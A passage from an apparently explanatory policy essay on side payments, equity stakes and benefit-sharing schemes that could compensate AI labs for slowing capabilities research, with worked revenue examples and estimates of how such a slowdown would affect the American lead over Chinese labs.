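| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter version, with a 15% cap on capabilities from January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They do not think a year is enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use that time to reach a more durable agreement.

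A lab gets something to sell in exchange for slowing down, which is the important feature for side payments. In the example, the computing power available for customers grows to about 2.7 times its original level. If the lab could use all of it, its revenue would rise as long as the unit price fell by less than 63%.

Not every lab could make up for lower prices by selling more. In a hypothetical example, two labs each earn $10 billion a year from customers, and prices fall by 40% because the whole industry has more to sell. The first lab has been turning customers away for lack of chips and can sell everything, so its revenue rises to about $16 billion. The second sells only 50% more than before, so its revenue falls to $9 billion. The first lab could pay the second $1 billion and still be $5 billion better off. The payment would come from money the agreement had earned it, whereas under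 the common ceiling B and C had to find part of A's payment elsewhere.

The labs most likely to gain revenue are therefore those with more demand than they can serve. A lab gains little if it has few customers or was counting on its next model to attract them. A company with other large businesses could use the spare chips in those businesses. The extra revenue may not last, because customers will eventually want better models and can switch to a lab outside the agreement if it has one.

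A lab's position also depends on more than revenue. A lab with four times as many chips as its rival would still have four times as many for research after both accepted the cap, so the plan would slow both labs to a similar degree unless the follower can do more with the same computing power. A percentage cap also rewards whichever lab can afford more chips, because 15% of a larger total allows more research.

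The plan would make it easier to tie payments to conduct. Labs would log how they use their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In the version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing every two weeks, which would let a payer stop an instalment soon after a breach. They admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. The hardest part may be deciding what counts as capabilities research, since much safety work also makes models more useful.

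### Equity in a joint project

A more ambitious form of compensation is to give the losing lab part ownership of whatever replaces the race. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, proposed modeling an international project to build AGI on Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Member countries invested money in return for ownership shares, and their votes matched their shares. The United States began with 61%, so it kept control while giving its allies a reason not to build a competing system. MacAskill and Hadshar focus mainly on what states would gain from such a project.

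A company could hold a country's share in Intelsat only if that country's government chose it. The United States chose Comsat, a private corporation that Congress had created in 1962. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had paid for its own experimental satellite, Telstar, and hoped to run a satellite system itself, but Congress gave the international business to Comsat. Congress also reserved half of Comsat's first issue of shares for telephone and telegraph companies, and AT&T bought about 29% of Comsat.

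AT&T therefore lost its chance to own the new industry but bought a stake in the company that took it over. The right to buy those shares was its only compensation. AT&T had a profitable telephone business to fall back on, which a company like Anthropic doesn't have. A lab in the same position would probably demand the shares for free.

Compensating the leader with shares could take up a large part of the joint project's equity. Suppose the leader's frontier business is worth $200 billion and the joint project will be worth $600 billion. The leader needs a third of the shares to be no worse off. If the United States government wants half to keep control, only a sixth is left for all the other labs and countries combined. Non-voting shares would ease the dispute over control but leave less profit for the states to share.

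With equity, nobody has to estimate today what the leader's position would have been worth in ten years, because the value of the leader's shares will follow the value of the technology. But a lab that distrusts everyone else's judgment would still want enough votes to block dangerous decisions.

### Sharing benefits with states

Other proposals offer countries benefits in return for supporting an agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) discusses how countries with advanced AI could share resources such as computing power, access to the AI systems themselves, or part of the profits. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who also helped design the windfall clause, proposes an alliance that includes a similar exchange. Member states would regulate their own frontier labs, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise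 miss out, and cooperate to stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly through their control of advanced chips.

These forms of payment are easy to adapt to labs. Labs can offer a rival computing power, access to their models or a share of their profits, and make each conditional on good conduct. O'Keefe's combination of a reward for members and a restriction on outsiders also worked in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer.

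These proposals direct benefits mostly to countries that would otherwise get little from AI, so poorer countries have a stronger claim. A leading lab has the weakest claim on that basis, even though it may be the party least willing to join without a payment. In the four-lab example, a scheme based on need would give lab A nothing, while one based on loss would give it $18 billion. If one fund tried to do both, its founders would have to explain to poor countries why the largest payment went to a rich company.

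A government that received computing power as a side payment could still pass it on to a domestic lab if the lab accepted the limits, and could enforce that deal under its own law. This may be the most practical way to reach labs whose governments would not let them sign an agreement with American companies.

### Labs outside the agreement

Even if American labs agreed on all side payments among themselves, they could still lose ground to Chinese labs. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs were about six or seven months behind the frontier, and would be about 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress.

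The second figure comes largely from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the output of a better one. ChinaTalk suspects the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a follower can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have tested.

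ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If labs limited inputs such as computing power, the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all. If labs kept working at full speed but held finished models back for longer, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese labs would have nothing new to learn from in the meantime. Either slowdown would cost the American labs revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

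Its figures allow a rough check on the first case. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead is about three and a quarter months for each doubling of computing power. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 19% of a lab's computing power, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, is a reduction of about 1.75 doublings and would eventually shorten the lead by nearly six months. The remaining lead depends on how much ground Chinese labs can still recover by following.

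| Assumption about following | Lead now | Lead after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs recover half of the underlying lead | 6.5 months | 3.7 months |
| Chinese labs recover 6.5 months regardless | 6.5 months | 0.8 months |

The first assumption supports ChinaTalk's conclusion and seems more likely, since a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. The calculation ignores American labs' unreleased models, which ChinaTalk thinks are worth another two months. It also treats a cut in research as a cut in all computing power. Past trends may not continue once AI does most of the research.

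The benefit of following may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around this. In November the American government began requiring data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power. If the rule cut all of it off, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise from 16 to about 21, which would add a little over a month to the American lead by the same calculation.

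Losing even some business to outsiders could undermine an agreement among American labs. Suppose that under the common ceiling, a Chinese lab takes $5 billion of business from A and another $5 billion from B and C. A now needs $23 billion instead of $18 billion, while B and C earn only $10 billion from the agreement instead of $15 billion. B and C must therefore find $13 billion from other funds instead of $3 billion. If each lab also values the lower risk at $9 billion instead of $12 billion, because the Chinese lab is still racing, the surplus falls from $23 billion to $1 billion. Payments between A, B and C can redistribute these losses but can't remove them.

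American labs might also be able to afford to pay Chinese labs to slow down. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Hindustan Times describes DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as unprofitable companies that must keep releasing new models to raise funds, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and large stocks of chips. Permission to rent American chips, on the condition that the lab uses them to serve customers and lets someone check, might be worth more to a small lab than cash.

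The labs cannot make that offer, because the American government issues the licences, and both the government and Amodei want to keep the restrictions. Beijing would also have to let its companies accept. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit". In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argued that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She also said that open-weight models strengthen China's geopolitical position, since roughly 70% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are based on Chinese ones. A payment that covered a Chinese lab's lost revenue would not compensate its government for losing that influence.

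Permission to rent American chips will also become less valuable as China makes better ones. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it designed itself. If the US government ever wants to trade access for restraint, it can probably get more restraint now than in a few years.
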